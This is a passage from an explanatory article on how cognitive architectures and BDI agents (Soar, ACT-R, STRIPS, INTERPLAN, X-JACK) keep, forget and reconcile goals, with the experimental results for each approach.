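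An operator then stores the north site as the destination because it is reachable and unexplored. Soar adds "unexplored" to the set directly. It traces "reachable" back to the power and the bridge and adds those two facts. Next, an operator stores a northward heading because the destination is the north site. Soar adds nothing for this step, because the reasons for the destination are already in the set. Finally, a rule infers from the poor light that the headlamp should be on. This conclusion is also temporary, so Soar does not add the poor light.

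If the power fails, "power is sufficient" disappears from the top state. That fact is in the subgoal's dependency set, so Soar deletes the subgoal, including the destination and heading. If the robot still has to choose a destination, Soar opens a new subgoal and the agent starts again from the current facts. If the light improves instead, Soar withdraws the conclusion about the headlamp and keeps the rest of the subgoal.

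Wray and Laird tried the blocks-world case in which block 3 moves into the empty space. The agent on the old architecture failed because its programmer had assumed that blocks would not move by themselves. With the same knowledge, the new version of Soar immediately dropped the subtask of putting block 3 on the table, since the block was already there. The agent then stacked block 2 on block 3. If a fourth block fills the space instead, Soar removes only the subgoal of putting block 2 down, and the agent looks for another space.

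After Soar deletes a subgoal, the work restarts only if Soar creates the impasse again, and some versions did not always do this. Softpedia's *What's new in Soar 9.3.2* lists a December 2009 fix for this bug.

### Learned rules that could never apply

Stale conclusions also interfered with chunking. If the situation changes partway through a subgoal, the learned rule's conditions may combine facts from different moments.

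The manual's example is a driving robot that learns a rule requiring a red light and a green light at the same time. The robot could learn this rule if it stored one conclusion while the light was red and another after it turned green, then used both to produce a result. The rule can never apply because working traffic lights never show both. *Compilation of Non-Contemporaneous Constraints* (Wray, Laird and Jones, 1996) identified this as a problem with using methods designed for static domains, where the facts do not change during learning, in agents whose domains do change.

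A rule like this does not make the agent do anything wrong, but the agent gains nothing from its experience and has to work through the same subgoal next time. The goal dependency set prevents this by making Soar delete the subgoal when the red light changes, so the agent cannot combine a conclusion based on the red light with one based on the green. Wray and Laird report that agents in both of their test domains could then learn with little or no redesign. Many current agents benefit less because, according to Soar's *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, chunking is off by default.

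### Two experiments with the old and new architectures

Wray and Laird compared agents on the new architecture with agents that other programmers had already built for the old one. They divided the tasks the same way and changed the rules only where the new agents would otherwise have behaved incorrectly. This made it harder to favour the new architecture through better programming.

The first experiment used a simulated gripper, three blocks and a table nine blocks wide. The agents had to build the same tower from each of 981 starting positions, every possible arrangement except the goal. Nothing moved unless the agent moved it, so Wray and Laird expected little benefit from the mechanism. They chose this task to measure the mechanism's overhead when an agent hardly needed it.

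The second experiment used a smaller version of TacAir-Soar that flew only a few missions. A lead aircraft flew a patrol route and intercepted an enemy, while a second aircraft, the wing, kept formation with it. The researchers ran each architecture 99 times, for ten simulated minutes per run. Recording detailed data slowed an agent down, so in each run they randomly chose one of the two aircraft to do the recording and discarded its performance figures. They also fixed the simulated length of each decision cycle, so the number of decisions could not vary between architectures.

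| Average per run | Blocks, old | Blocks, new | Lead, old | Lead, new | Wing, old | Wing, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the agent | 188 | 175 | 591 | 539 | 591 | 539 |
| Decisions | 87.1 | 141.1 | 8,974 | 8,974 | 8,958 | 8,958 |
| Rule firings | 720.3 | 855.6 | 2,438 | 2,064 | 16,540 | 6,321 |
| Commands sent | not reported | not reported | 109.1 | 142.8 | 1,704 | 869 |
| Processor time (ms) | 413.1 | 391.6 | 1,683 | 1,030 | 12,576 | 2,175 |

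In the blocks world, the number of decisions rose by 62% because Soar kept removing subtasks and restarting them. For example, the agent chose to stack a block when its gripper was empty. As soon as it picked the block up, the gripper was no longer empty, so Soar withdrew the subtask and the agent had to select it again.

Wray and Laird removed 29 rules from this agent, mainly rules for ending subtasks that were no longer appropriate, and added 16 that covered what to do when the agent was already holding a block. The old agent could not solve any problem that began with it holding a block, but its programmer had not needed such rules because Soar never interrupted a subtask while the agent was holding one.

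Processor time fell by about 5%, even though the agent made more decisions and fired more rules. An informal check of several runs found 10–15% fewer partial matches, because the added rules had more specific conditions than the ones they replaced. Wray and Laird did not expect this reduction in every task. The experiment shows that the mechanism did not slow the agent in a static task, but the small gain in speed probably came from the particular rules.

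The wing's processor time fell by more than 80%, but mostly because the new agent stored its commands in a different place. In the old agent, each subtask stored its own commands to the aircraft. Other subtasks could not read them and sometimes sent the same command again. The new agent had to store these commands in the top state, where every subtask could read them, and the duplicates stopped. A programmer could probably have made this change on the old architecture too. The wing benefited most because it had to adjust its position almost constantly.

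The lead's 39% reduction is a better guide to what other agents might gain, although it also reflects changes to the rules. The lead sent more commands than before. During a hard turn, Soar sometimes removed and rebuilt the subtask for choosing a heading, and the agent then ordered a turn to 90.1 degrees just after ordering one to 90.2.

Neither experiment measured how often the old agents pursued stale subgoals or how many mistakes the new architecture prevented. The main evidence for better behaviour is the single test with the moved block. The experiments do show that agents could do the same tasks with 7–9% fewer rules, and Wray and Laird point out that the removed rules were often the hardest to write.

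### The costs of starting again

Deleting a subgoal is wasteful if the agent immediately needs it again, and the agent's own actions can cause this. Soar's *Design Dogma*, a set of guidelines from a graduate student's conversations with Laird, describes an agent that selects an operator to turn towards an object at a certain angle. As the agent turns, the angle changes, and Soar withdraws the operator before the turn is complete. The guidelines recommend recording only whether the object is to the left, to the right or straight ahead, so that the agent can keep turning left until the object is in front of it.

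A fact can also disappear and return even though it stayed true. Marinier calls this blinking in *General guidance*. Suppose a rule sets a flag when a sensor value is greater than 5. If the value rises from 6 to 7, Soar withdraws the flag and immediately creates it again. A goal that depends on the flag may disappear and return on every cycle, so that the agent makes no progress toward it. Marinier recommends writing the condition as "there is no value of 5 or less", so that Soar doesn't withdraw the flag when the value rises.

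Some subgoals take so long that frequent interruptions would keep the agent from ever finishing them. Marinier normally advises programmers to build a complex result inside a subgoal and pass it up only when it is complete. For these long subgoals, he suggests passing up each part as soon as it is ready, so that the finished parts survive if Soar deletes the subgoal. The programmer can also consider splitting the work into several smaller goals.

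The air-combat agents became slower to fire, with the average time between an enemy coming into range and a missile launch rising from 0.268 to 0.945 seconds. Part of the delay came from splitting one subtask into several, so steps that had once taken a single decision now took several. The agents also kept restarting their preparations as the aircraft moved. Wray and Laird argue that this made their aim more accurate, and they did not see enemy aircraft escape because of the delay. The delay could matter more in a task with a tighter deadline.

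Wray and Laird made 235 changes to convert the old air-combat agent, equivalent to about 40% of its original 591 rules. They deleted 111 rules, added 59 and edited 65. Many of the deletions and additions came from moving a rule to a different subtask. They estimated that converting the full version of TacAir-Soar would take many months. A new agent would not need this conversion, since its programmer could design it for the new architecture from the start.

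Some of the changes were necessary because the old agents depended on inconsistencies in their own processing. For example, one set of rules cleaned up a subtask's data when the reasons for the subtask had gone but it was still active. Soar's new architecture removed the subtask before these rules could fire, so Wray and Laird made the data temporary, and it disappeared along with the reasons for the subtask.

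The missile launch had a more serious problem. A single subtask pressed the fire button and then counted for a few seconds while the missile cleared the aircraft. The subtask could start only if the agent had not already launched a missile, and this condition became false when the missile left the aircraft. The old architecture let the subtask finish anyway, but the new one removed it before the agent could count. The agent therefore never recognised that it had a missile in flight to guide, and it kept pressing the button until it had fired all its missiles. Wray and Laird fixed this by putting the waiting into a separate subtask that required a newly launched missile.

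Deleting a subgoal also does not undo what the agent has done in the world. Wray and Laird use the example of a cook who has to take an injured child to hospital and should turn off the stove before leaving. If the agent drops the subgoal of cooking dinner, it loses its record that the stove is on. The programmer has to store a reminder in the top state and write rules that act on it. If a sequence must not stop halfway, the programmer can also copy the facts it needs into the top state. The sequence then relies on the copies, so changes in the original facts do not interrupt it.

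Soar never deletes persistent conclusions in the top state in response to a change, because there is no higher state for them to depend on. They can therefore still become stale, and the programmer must write rules to remove them. The *Design Dogma* warns that removal can fail if something interrupts the operator meant to do it. According to the manual, many Soar systems will have to keep most of their persistent conclusions in the top state, especially systems that act in a changing environment.

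### Is deleting the whole subgoal an overreaction?

According to the manual, analysis and experiments suggest that deleting the whole subgoal takes less computation than finding the particular conclusion that has become outdated, though the deletion may seem "a severe over-reaction". The experimental evidence is indirect, because Wray and Laird do not report testing the two remedies on the same task. They compared the more precise method with the original agent in Air-Soar, and whole-subgoal deletion with the old architecture in two other domains.

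They also argue that deletion should lose little useful work when a programmer has divided the task well. The conclusions in each subgoal should then depend on mostly the same facts, so a change that undermines one will usually undermine the others. If two conclusions in a subgoal depend on entirely different facts, the subgoal should probably be split in two. Frequent rebuilding can show a programmer where to split it. On the old architecture, the first sign of a problem was often strange behaviour with no obvious cause.

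A system could use the same information to reconsider a plan before discarding it. RETSINA, a system for building agents, monitored the facts behind a plan and alerted its planner when one changed, so the planner could decide whether to repair the plan. This avoids some unnecessary restarts, but deciding takes time, and repairing a plan can take as much computation as making a new one. Soar's automatic deletion is reasonable when subgoals are small and quick to rebuild, but Wray and Laird acknowledge that constant rebuilding could be "debilitating" in a task that can't be divided into nearly independent parts.

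## What happened when agents forgot their goals?

Early versions of Soar and ACT-R hardly ever lost a goal they still needed, because both kept their goals in a stack that lost nothing. Researchers learned how forgetting affects goal pursuit by making these architectures forget. Some wanted to model people more accurately, and others wanted to know how far Soar depended on perfect memory.

### A stack that never lost a goal

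In the ACT-R of the late 1990s, the newest goal on the stack controlled behaviour. When a model finished that goal, it removed it from the stack, and the next newest took over, however long it had been waiting. *Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) quotes John Anderson and Christian Lebiere, who described this version in 1998, as "not being particularly sanguine about this feature". Anderson and Lebiere had not stressed the assumption because most of the tasks they modelled had few levels of goals. They thought research on the Tower of Hanoi, which has many levels, might expose problems.

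Altmann and Trafton (1999), in *Memory for Goals*, had already argued that the goal stack was a poor model of people. A goal stack makes memory for goals perfect, but people forget halfway through an errand what it was for. They also take their copies and leave the originals in the photocopier. If people had a goal stack, the goal of making copies would stay on it until they had finished every smaller step, including retrieving the originals.

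The stack also implies that people work on their newest goal first. VanLehn, Ball and Kowalski (1989), in *Non-LIFO Execution of Cognitive Procedures*, found that people doing arithmetic took up their goals in highly variable orders, which individual strategies explained better than a stack did. Finally, the stack keeps goals available without effort, whereas other studies had linked people's working-memory capacity to their goal errors in the Tower of Hanoi.

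Altmann and Trafton proposed that architectures limit the stack to two goals. Modellers could still use it to direct attention and support learning. But it would be too short to store a task's goals, so they would have to explain how people remember those goals.

### The time it takes to retrieve a goal

Suppose someone playing the Tower of Hanoi has four disks on peg A and wants to move the largest, disk 4, to peg C. Disk 3 must first go to B, so disk 2 must go to C, so disk 1 must go to B. Only disk 1 can move immediately. The other three goals have to wait, and the player must remember them or work them out again.

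Anderson and Scott Douglass studied memory for such goals in 2001. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, by Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, reports that they trained people to plan in this way, and that people took longer and made more mistakes when they had to create more subgoals. *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption*, by Hodgetts and Jones, describes the results for problems that took 15 moves. People were slower at moves where they had to retrieve a goal. The longer ago they had formed the goal, the slower they were and the more likely they were to have forgotten it.

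Setting a goal aside explained very little of the variation in move times. Anderson and Douglass concluded that people do not spend effort preparing to remember a goal, even though they may forget it as a result.

They also built an ACT-R model that did not use the stack. It stored each subgoal as an ordinary memory, with a pointer to the goal above it, and these memories faded with time. The model could forget a goal, but it could not confuse one goal with another, because the pointer always identified the right one.

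### The goal-activation model

Altmann and Trafton's 2002 model goes further and lets old goals compete with the current one. Each goal has an activation, a number that rises when the agent brings the goal to mind and falls as time passes. When the agent asks itself what it is doing, it gets whichever goal is most active at that moment. The activation of a goal is

*m* = ln(*n* / √*T*)

where *m* is the activation, ln is the natural logarithm, *n* is the number of times the agent has sampled the goal (brought it to mind), and *T* is the goal's age, here in tenths of a second. The agent can sample a goal once every tenth of a second. A goal that it has just created and sampled once has an activation of ln(1/√1) = 0, which is also the threshold below which it cannot retrieve a goal.

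In ACT-R, the time to retrieve a memory is proportional to e^(−*m*), which for this formula equals √*T*/*n*. A goal that the agent does not sample again therefore takes twice as long to retrieve when it is four times as old. This fits Anderson and Douglass's finding that people retrieved older goals more slowly.

Activation also has random noise, so an old goal can briefly become more active than the current one. Altmann and Trafton call the expected activation of the most active old goal the interference level. If a new goal arises at regular intervals and the agent samples each one equally often, the interference level is approximately

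ln *n* − ½ ln *t* − *s* ln(1/(2*s*) − 1)

where *t* is the interval between new goals and *s* is the amount of noise, which must be below 0.5. For the Tower of Hanoi, they estimated that people formed 23 goals in about 150 seconds, or roughly one every seven seconds, so *t* is 70 tenths of a second. They set *s* at 0.3.

A new goal has to rise above the interference level before it can reliably control behaviour, so the agent first strengthens it by sampling it repeatedly. But a goal strengthened now will interfere with later goals, so more strengthening is not always better. The figures below come from applying the two formulas to three amounts of strengthening.

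| Samples per goal | Time spent | Peak activation | Interference level | Margin | Age at which activation reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 s | 0.80 | −0.39 | 1.20 | 2.5 s |
| 15 | 1.5 s | 1.35 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 22.5 s |
| 30 | 3.0 s | 1.70 | 1.40 | 0.30 | 90 s |

With five samples, the new goal is much stronger than the old ones, but the agent loses it after 2.5 seconds, before the next goal arrives at seven seconds. With 30 samples, the new goal lasts for a minute and a half, but so do all the earlier ones, and their strengths are so close that noise will often make the agent retrieve the wrong goal. Altmann and Trafton put the best compromise at one to two seconds of strengthening per goal. People spent about 2.4 seconds per goal on moves that required planning, which leaves time to strengthen each goal and use it to work out the next.

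Goal fading is useful because it makes the agent periodically check what it should be doing. An agent whose current goal never weakened might pursue it for too long.

### Cues for resuming a suspended goal

A suspended goal is harder to retrieve because the agent has adopted other goals more recently. Suppose the agent samples goal 1 fifteen times, and seven seconds later samples goal 2 fifteen times. After another seven seconds, goal 1 has an activation of 0.24 and goal 2 has 0.58. If the agent then tries to retrieve the goal it was working on, it will probably retrieve goal 2, even if that goal is already finished.

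The agent needs a cue to recover goal 1. In ACT-R, attending to a cue raises the activation of the memories linked to it. If the agent attends to a single cue, each linked memory gains *S* − ln *f*, where *f* is the number of memories linked to the cue. Anderson and colleagues often estimate *S* at about 2. A cue linked only to goal 1 would raise that goal's activation to 2.24, far above goal 2's. A cue linked to eight memories would add 2 − ln 8, or about −0.08, and would not help.

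The link between a cue and a goal has to exist before the agent needs it. ACT-R forms the link when the agent attends to the cue while sampling the goal, so the cue must be present both when the agent suspends the goal and when it tries to resume it. In the Tower of Hanoi, a disk can serve as the cue because the player looks at it when deciding where it should go and sees it again when a move uncovers it.

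A cue can also be another thought. Altmann and Trafton use this idea to explain why drivers fill up and leave the fuel cap on the pump. While the tank is filling, the goal of getting fuel keeps the later step of replacing the cap active. Once the tank is full, the goal no longer keeps that step active, and the driver needs another cue, such as the step that normally comes just before replacing the cap.

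### Tests of the model

Altmann and Trafton adjusted their simulation to match the time people took between moves in an earlier Tower of Hanoi experiment. They then used it, without further adjustment, to predict how many moves people would need.

| Average moves per puzzle | Four disks | Five disks |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest possible | 15 | 31 |
| Anderson and Lebiere's stack-based model | 15 | 31 |
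| Goal-activation model | 17.7 | 50.6 |
| People | 19.2 | 53.5 |

The stack-based model matched the move times equally well, so the times don't distinguish the two accounts. The errors are better evidence against the stack, since a model that never loses a goal never strays from the shortest solution. Altmann and Trafton also ran their simulation with goal retrieval disabled, so it had to plan again from the largest misplaced disk. It then explained 52% of the variation in five-disk move times, down from 95%. They had no direct evidence that people used the disks as cues, only that a simulation could solve the puzzle that way.

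The simulation sometimes retrieved a goal it had already achieved, because each plan stored only one destination per disk and some disks had to move more than once. It handled these stale goals by checking the puzzle. If the disk was already where the goal would put it, a rule switched the simulation to the next larger disk.

Interruptions provide another test, because a moment to prepare should help people under the goal-activation model, while Anderson and Douglass's account gives no reason to expect this. Hodgetts and Jones gave 24 students puzzles that required rearranging five coloured disks in six moves. On 6 of 25 trials, a short questionnaire about their mood interrupted them after the third move. In one session it covered the whole screen immediately, and in the other the puzzle stayed visible. Across this and further experiments, people resumed faster if they had a chance to prepare,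 and more slowly if the researchers changed the visual cues during the interruption.

These results favour the goal-activation model, although preparing does not always help. Hodgetts and Jones cite studies in which people who were encouraged to rehearse their goals or make notes did worse because interference increased. In an earlier paper, *Interruption of the tower of London task*, they found that people took longer to retrieve a goal after a longer suspension, as both models predict, and after a more complex interruption.

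### What replaced the stack in ACT-R

In ACT-R 5.0, which Anderson and colleagues described in 2004, the goal buffer keeps track of the model's current task, including its place in a calculation and any partial results. *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R* (2017) describes the same arrangement, with one goal or subgoal in the buffer at a time. Altmann and Trafton had proposed a limit of two.

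If an ACT-R model replaces the goal in its buffer with a subgoal and later needs the original, it generally has to retrieve it from declarative memory, its long-term store of facts. The goal's activation determines how likely the retrieval is to succeed and how long it takes, as with any other fact. Laird notes that the small buffers make ACT-R models rely heavily on declarative memory for intermediate results. Developers of practical ACT-R applications often add task-specific buffers, which give the model more places to keep information it must not lose.

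Anderson and colleagues were not certain that a single goal buffer was right either. In a brain-imaging study that followed Anderson and Douglass's experiment, people made one Tower of Hanoi move every 16 seconds. Activity in three separate brain regions increased with the number of subgoals they had to create. Anderson and colleagues therefore considered that the information their theory assigned to one module might be divided among several.

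### What forgetting did to Soar

Richard Cooper and colleagues added forgetting to Soar to find out how much the architecture depended on unlimited working memory, using a method described in *Perseverative Subgoaling and Production System Models of Problem Solving* (Cooper, 1996). Soar kept a record of each rule firing so that the same rule would not fire twice on the same facts. In the modified version, each record typically had about a 1 in 500 chance of disappearing on each cycle. When a record disappeared, so did everything that firing had added to working memory. With the record gone, the rule could fire again and restore what was lost.

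Because the 1 in 500 chance applies to every record, an agent with 100 records would lose at least one on about 18% of its cycles.

The modified Soar worked on two versions of a standard puzzle in which a monkey has to reach some bananas. Occasionally the program solved a subgoal, forgot the answer before using it, and solved the subgoal again. Cooper calls this perseverative subgoaling. The agent succeeds at each subgoal, unlike one that creates new subgoals endlessly.

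More often, the modified Soar broke down completely and fell back on its default behaviour. Cooper traced this to Soar's default rules. When one entry was in working memory, some of these rules relied on certain others being there too, without checking. This was safe in ordinary Soar, but it failed once entries could disappear separately.

### Conditions for recovery

From these breakdowns, Cooper worked out what a rule-based system needs in order to forget a result and recover. It must be free to fire a rule again when that rule's result is lost. Its rules must also be fine-grained, each adding only one entry to working memory and checking for every entry it needs. Finally, the system must not forget why it is solving a subgoal, or it could finish the subgoal and have no goal to return to. Cooper claims only that no simpler system could recover in this way, not that every system must meet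 these conditions.

He tested them in a small model that added large numbers column by column. The top-level goal of adding the numbers had a subgoal for each column, and each of those had four subgoals of its own: get the digits, add them, add any carry from the previous column, and split the result into a digit to write and a digit to carry. The model always had access to the numbers being added, but it had to hold its own results in memory. On each cycle, a separate process could delete entries from working memory, but only those at the ends of branches, so it could not delete a goal that still had subgoals.

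In one run, the model added 895 and 267 with a 3% chance of losing each such entry per cycle, three times the highest rate that Cooper and colleagues had tried in Soar. The model processed the units column between cycles 4 and 10 and the tens column between cycles 15 and 22. By cycle 25 it had lost the result for the units, so it processed that column again before going on to the hundreds. It gave the correct answer, 1,162, on cycle 49.

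Forgetting slowed the model much more on longer sums. With a 10% chance of loss, the model took on average 1.6 times as long as normal for two columns, 3.2 times for three and 13.5 times for four. A longer sum takes more cycles, which gives each result more time to disappear, and every repetition adds more cycles.

Writing results down made the model faster and its times less variable. In ten trials on four-column sums with a 3% chance of loss, it averaged 59.1 cycles when it had to remember the column results and 47.1 when it could store them where they would not fade. The standard deviation fell from 12.5 cycles to 2.5.

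The model always finished unless it lost the top-level goal at the very start, but its answer was sometimes wrong. It added a carry only if it found one in working memory, so when a carry had disappeared, it added the column as if there had been none. In the sum above, losing the carry from the units would give 1,152. Cooper could have made the model work out a forgotten carry again, but left the fault in because people seem to make the same mistake.

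### Where the links between goals are kept

Soar met the condition about remembering why it was solving a subgoal because the architecture maintains the link from each substate to the state above, so programmers did not have to do anything special. Cooper's forgetting process deleted only what rules had added, so it could not delete these links. The current version of Soar can also forget working-memory entries whose activation falls too low, but Laird reports that developers rarely use this feature, because an agent's own reasoning usually removes what it no longer needs.

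In many other systems, rules set the subgoals and store the links between goals and subgoals as ordinary entries in memory. Such a link can fade like any other memory or lose out to a newer one, much as a language-model agent can lose track of its goal over a long transcript. Cooper's addition model stored its links this way and avoided the problem only because its deletion process spared any goal with subgoals. Cooper considered this separate process unsatisfactory, since forgetting should be a property of the memory itself.

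Links from each subgoal to the goal above it are useful in a model of people if they can fade, because the model can then make human errors. An agent that has to finish its task is safer if the architecture holds those links, but this protects only the links themselves. Cooper's modified Soar kept all of them and still usually broke down, because its rules depended on other entries that had disappeared.

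## How did goals interfere with one another?

An agent can remember all its goals and still undo one it has already achieved while working on another. Planning researchers found this problem in a puzzle with only three blocks, before Soar or ACT-R existed.

### The Sussman anomaly

As in the GPS example, block C is on block A, block B stands alone, and one goal is to have A on B. Here a second goal is to have B on C, so the finished tower has C at the bottom, B in the middle and A on top. Gerald Sussman described this problem in 1973 as an anomalous situation for his program HACKER, and researchers now call it the Sussman anomaly. Tate (1975), in *Interacting Goals and Their Use*, works through it with two actions. "Clear" takes everything off the top of a block, and "put" moves one clear block onto another.

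| Action | A on B first | B on C first | Steps interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear A | Put B on C | Clear A |
| 2 | Put A on B | Clear A, which removes B and C | Put B on C |
| 3 | Clear B, which removes A | Put A on B | Put A on B |
| 4 | Put B on C | Clear B, which removes A | |
| 5 | Put A on B | Put B on C | |
| 6 | | Put A on B | |

If the agent first puts A on B, it has to take A off before it can move B. If it first puts B on C, A ends up at the bottom of a pile of three, and the agent has to take the pile apart to reach it. In the three-action solution, the agent interrupts its work on one goal to achieve the other. It clears A, puts B on C, and then puts A on B.

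STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971, could not find the three-action solution. It relied on what Sussman called a linear assumption, that a program can achieve its goals one after another and that each will stay achieved while it works on the next. STRIPS could reverse the order of the two goals if it failed, but it could not put a step for one goal between two steps for the other. It also did not detect when it undid "A on B". It later found that goal unmet and achieved it again, which produced the five-action plan.

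HACKER detected this interference with a mechanism called protection, which kept a record of achieved goals and checked for actions that would violate them. When clearing B violated "A on B", HACKER reversed the order of the goals. That order caused another violation, so HACKER allowed the first violation and produced the same plan as STRIPS.

Tate's own program, INTERPLAN, used the two violations to work out what to change. In the reversed order, clearing A had undone "B on C", so INTERPLAN moved "clear A" to just before "put B on C" and found the three-action plan. This took about two seconds of processor time.

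INTERPLAN still began by assuming that the goals would not interact, and considered other orders only when it found a contradiction. Tate defended this assumption as a very powerful heuristic. It lets a planner avoid searching through many possible orders, of which usually only a few matter. Two plans of five steps each can be interleaved in 252 ways, and two plans of ten steps each in 184,756.

STRIPS at least reached the goal, because an agent can always rebuild a tower. Some interactions don't allow this kind of repair. Tate mentions the problem of swapping the values in two computer registers. If a program copies the second value into the first register, it overwrites the first value, and no later step can recover that value unless the program saved it elsewhere.

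### Preconditions, resources and attention

In the tower problem, work on one goal destroys a condition that another goal needs. *Reasoning about Goal-Plan Trees in Autonomous Agents* (Shaw, 2010) describes how this could happen to a Mars rover with orders to take soil samples at two sites. The rover drives to site A for one goal, but before taking the sample, it leaves for site B to pursue the other goal. It then returns to A for the first goal. In the worst case, it drives back and forth until it runs out of energy and never takes a sample. Each time it leaves a site without sampling, it breaks a causal link, which exists when one step produces an effect that a later step needs. Here, driving to the site puts the rover where it needs to be to take the sample.

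Goals can also compete for a limited resource. In Shaw's example, an agent has 100 units of energy, and its two goals need 80 and 60. It could achieve either one, but if it pursues both at once, it will probably run out of energy before finishing either. If the goals need at least 60 and 40, the agent can achieve both by choosing the plan that uses the least energy for each. Taking turns helps when goals share a reusable resource, such as a radio channel, but not when they share energy, which can be used only once.

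Even goals that need different resources and do not affect each other's conditions can compete for attention. A simulated pilot may need to answer a radio message during a long flight, but if the flight goal occupies the agent completely, the message has to wait.

Some goals are incompatible. Shaw cites a philosopher's example of a person who wants to be drunk 24 hours a day and to become a skilful violinist. No ordering of steps can satisfy both goals, so the person has to give one up. Two contradictory instructions can put a language-model agent in the same position.

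### Unrelated goals on Soar's single stack

Competition for attention was a particular problem in Soar because every subgoal on its single stack serves the one above it, so the stack cannot hold two unrelated goals side by side. A pilot agent that has selected "fly to the waypoint" in its top state cannot select "answer the radio" there without replacing the flight operator and losing the substates beneath it. Jones, Laird, Tambe and Rosenbloom addressed interacting goals in *Generating Behavior in Response to Interacting Goals* (1994), while building simulated pilots in Soar. In *concurrent goals*, Marinier describes four ways Soar programmers have dealt with the problem.

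TacAir-Soar used floating subgoals. When a radio message arrived during a flight, the agent added a subgoal for it at the bottom of the stack, dealt with the message and went on flying. This kept the flight goal in place, but the stack represented answering the radio as part of flying to a waypoint, which some of the programmers disliked. A rule that Soar learned from handling the message could also include irrelevant facts about the flight, so it might never apply again. And if the flight subgoal ended early, Soar would delete everything beneath it, including an unfinished reply.

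A programmer can instead write a joint goal, such as "walk and chew gum", with its own rules for alternating between the two activities. This requires a separate joint goal for every combination that might arise. Ten goals form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, so most programmers avoid this method unless they need only one or two joint goals.

The third option is to let one goal interrupt another. Marinier's example is an agent that counts to 100 in a substate but gives priority to answering any message that arrives. When it selects the operator for the message, Soar deletes the counting substate, so the agent later starts again from zero. If a message arrives at every fiftieth step, the agent never reaches 100. If it also reports each number to another system, that system receives the early numbers repeatedly. The programmer can avoid both problems by storing the count in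 the top state, so that the agent continues from where it stopped, but must then write a rule to remove the count at the end.

Sam Wintermute, another Soar programmer, tried to write general rules that would store this information for any goal. They mostly worked, but they identified each goal by its name. If a more important radio message arrived while the agent was handling another, both goals had the same name, so the rules could not match each record to its goal. The rules also had no general way to detect when a goal was finished and its record could be deleted.

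The last method avoids the stack for most purposes. The New Goal System (NGS), a set of programming tools for Soar, keeps all goals and their data in a pool in the top state. Rules propose operators for every active goal, and Soar typically picks one at random. The counting goal therefore stays in the pool while the agent answers a message, and counting resumes afterward.

NGS solves the attention problem but makes it easier for goals to interfere in other ways. One goal can change data that another is using, and programmers find it harder to write uninterruptible sequences. Chunking also stops working, because the agent hardly uses substates. If Shaw's rover had both sampling goals in such a pool, then each time it reached a site it would be equally likely to take the sample or leave for the other site. On average, it would make one wasted trip before taking its first sample. It would almost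 certainly get its samples eventually if its energy lasted, but a rule that kept it at the site until it had finished would avoid the waste.

### Goal-plan trees and summary information

BDI agents can work on several intentions at once, so they were exposed to this kind of interference from the start. Winikoff writes in *An Integrated Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions* that most platforms for building them could not detect interactions between goals. Programmers therefore had to foresee the conflicts themselves.

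*Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff, 2003) uses the fact that a BDI agent's plans are written in advance, so a program can search them for conflicts before the agent acts. The program represents each top-level goal as a goal-plan tree. Each goal branches into alternative plans for achieving it, and each plan branches into subgoals, which have plans of their own. The agent has to complete only one plan for each goal, but it has to achieve every subgoal in that plan.

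In their example, a rover has the goal of testing soil at a site. The plan's subgoals are to drive to the site, analyse the soil and transmit the results. The rover has two plans for transmitting, either from where it is or after driving closer to its lander.

The program works up from the bottom of the tree and gives each goal and plan a summary of what everything below it could need or change. For resources, this can be a minimum and a maximum. Suppose driving to the site uses 30 units of energy and the analysis uses 10. Transmitting from the site uses 15 units. Alternatively, driving closer uses 20 and transmitting from there uses 5. Transmission therefore uses 15 or 25 units, and the whole goal uses between 55 and 65.

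If the rover has 140 units, it can safely accept two such goals, because they cost at most 130. If it has 100, it should not accept both, because they cost at least 110. With 120 units, it can achieve both as long as it uses the cheaper transmission plan at least once.

For conditions in the world, the summary separates definite effects, which occur whichever plan the agent chooses, from possible effects, which occur only under some plans. If a goal *G* has alternative plans *P*₁ to *P*ₙ, and *D* stands for a set of definite effects, then

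*D*(*G*) = *D*(*P*₁) ∩ *D*(*P*₂) ∩ … ∩ *D*(*P*ₙ)

where ∩ means "in both sets". Any effect that appears in some of the plans but not in *D*(*G*) is only possible. Being at the site is a definite effect of the soil goal, and being near the lander is a possible one.

The summary also has to cover temporary effects. Yao, de Silva and Logan note in *Reasoning about the Executability of Goal-Plan Trees* that Thangarajah and colleagues count an effect if it occurs at any stage, whereas an earlier method by Bradley Clement and Edmund Durfee counts only effects that remain at the end. A rover that visits site A and finishes near the lander is not at A when the plan ends, but the visit still conflicts with a goal that needs the rover to stay at site B during that time.

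When the agent considers a new goal, it compares that goal's summary with those of its existing goals. It can start on the new goal immediately if the goal is definitely safe, and it suspends the goal if a conflict is certain, until the risk of conflict has passed. The agent also protects causal links while it acts. For example, once a rover reaches site A to take a sample, any step that would move it elsewhere has to wait until it has taken the sample.

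The agent can also use the same summaries to find where goals help each other. If two goals both require the rover to transmit results, the agent can merge the transmissions. It must be careful about waiting for a merge that is possible but not guaranteed, because it may choose a different plan for the other goal and never reach the step it was waiting for.

### Tests with and without goal reasoning

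Thangarajah and Padgham added these methods to JACK, a commercial toolkit for BDI agents, and compared the result, X-JACK, with the original. They used trees two and five levels deep and varied how many goals ran in parallel and how strongly the goals competed. X-JACK achieved more goals, and Shaw reports that the reasoning added at most half a second in any experiment. When X-JACK could merge plans, it even finished slightly sooner. The experiments tested reasoning about resources, harmful effects and helpful effects separately, so they did not show whether the three would work together.

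In *Towards Alternative Approaches to Reasoning About Goals*, Shaw and Bordini combined reasoning about harmful and helpful effects. They represented goals and plans as Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places and a step can occur only when the right tokens are present. A token can mark a condition as protected, which blocks any step that would change it.

In their abstract test, an agent received 20 goals at random intervals and pursued them concurrently. Each goal set one or three shared variables and read them later. A goal failed if another goal had changed one of its values in the meantime. The researchers varied the number of variables and how long each value had to last, and ran each version 50 times. They also simulated a rover that had to carry out five tests at each of two, four or six sites. In both cases they compared the reasoning agent with one that ran the same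 plans without reasoning about interactions.

| Test | Goals achieved without reasoning | Goals achieved with reasoning | Plans run per goal achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, harmful effects only | 21–46% | 100% | not reported |
| Abstract, harmful and helpful effects | 57–83% | 100% | 25–39 without, 10–14 with |
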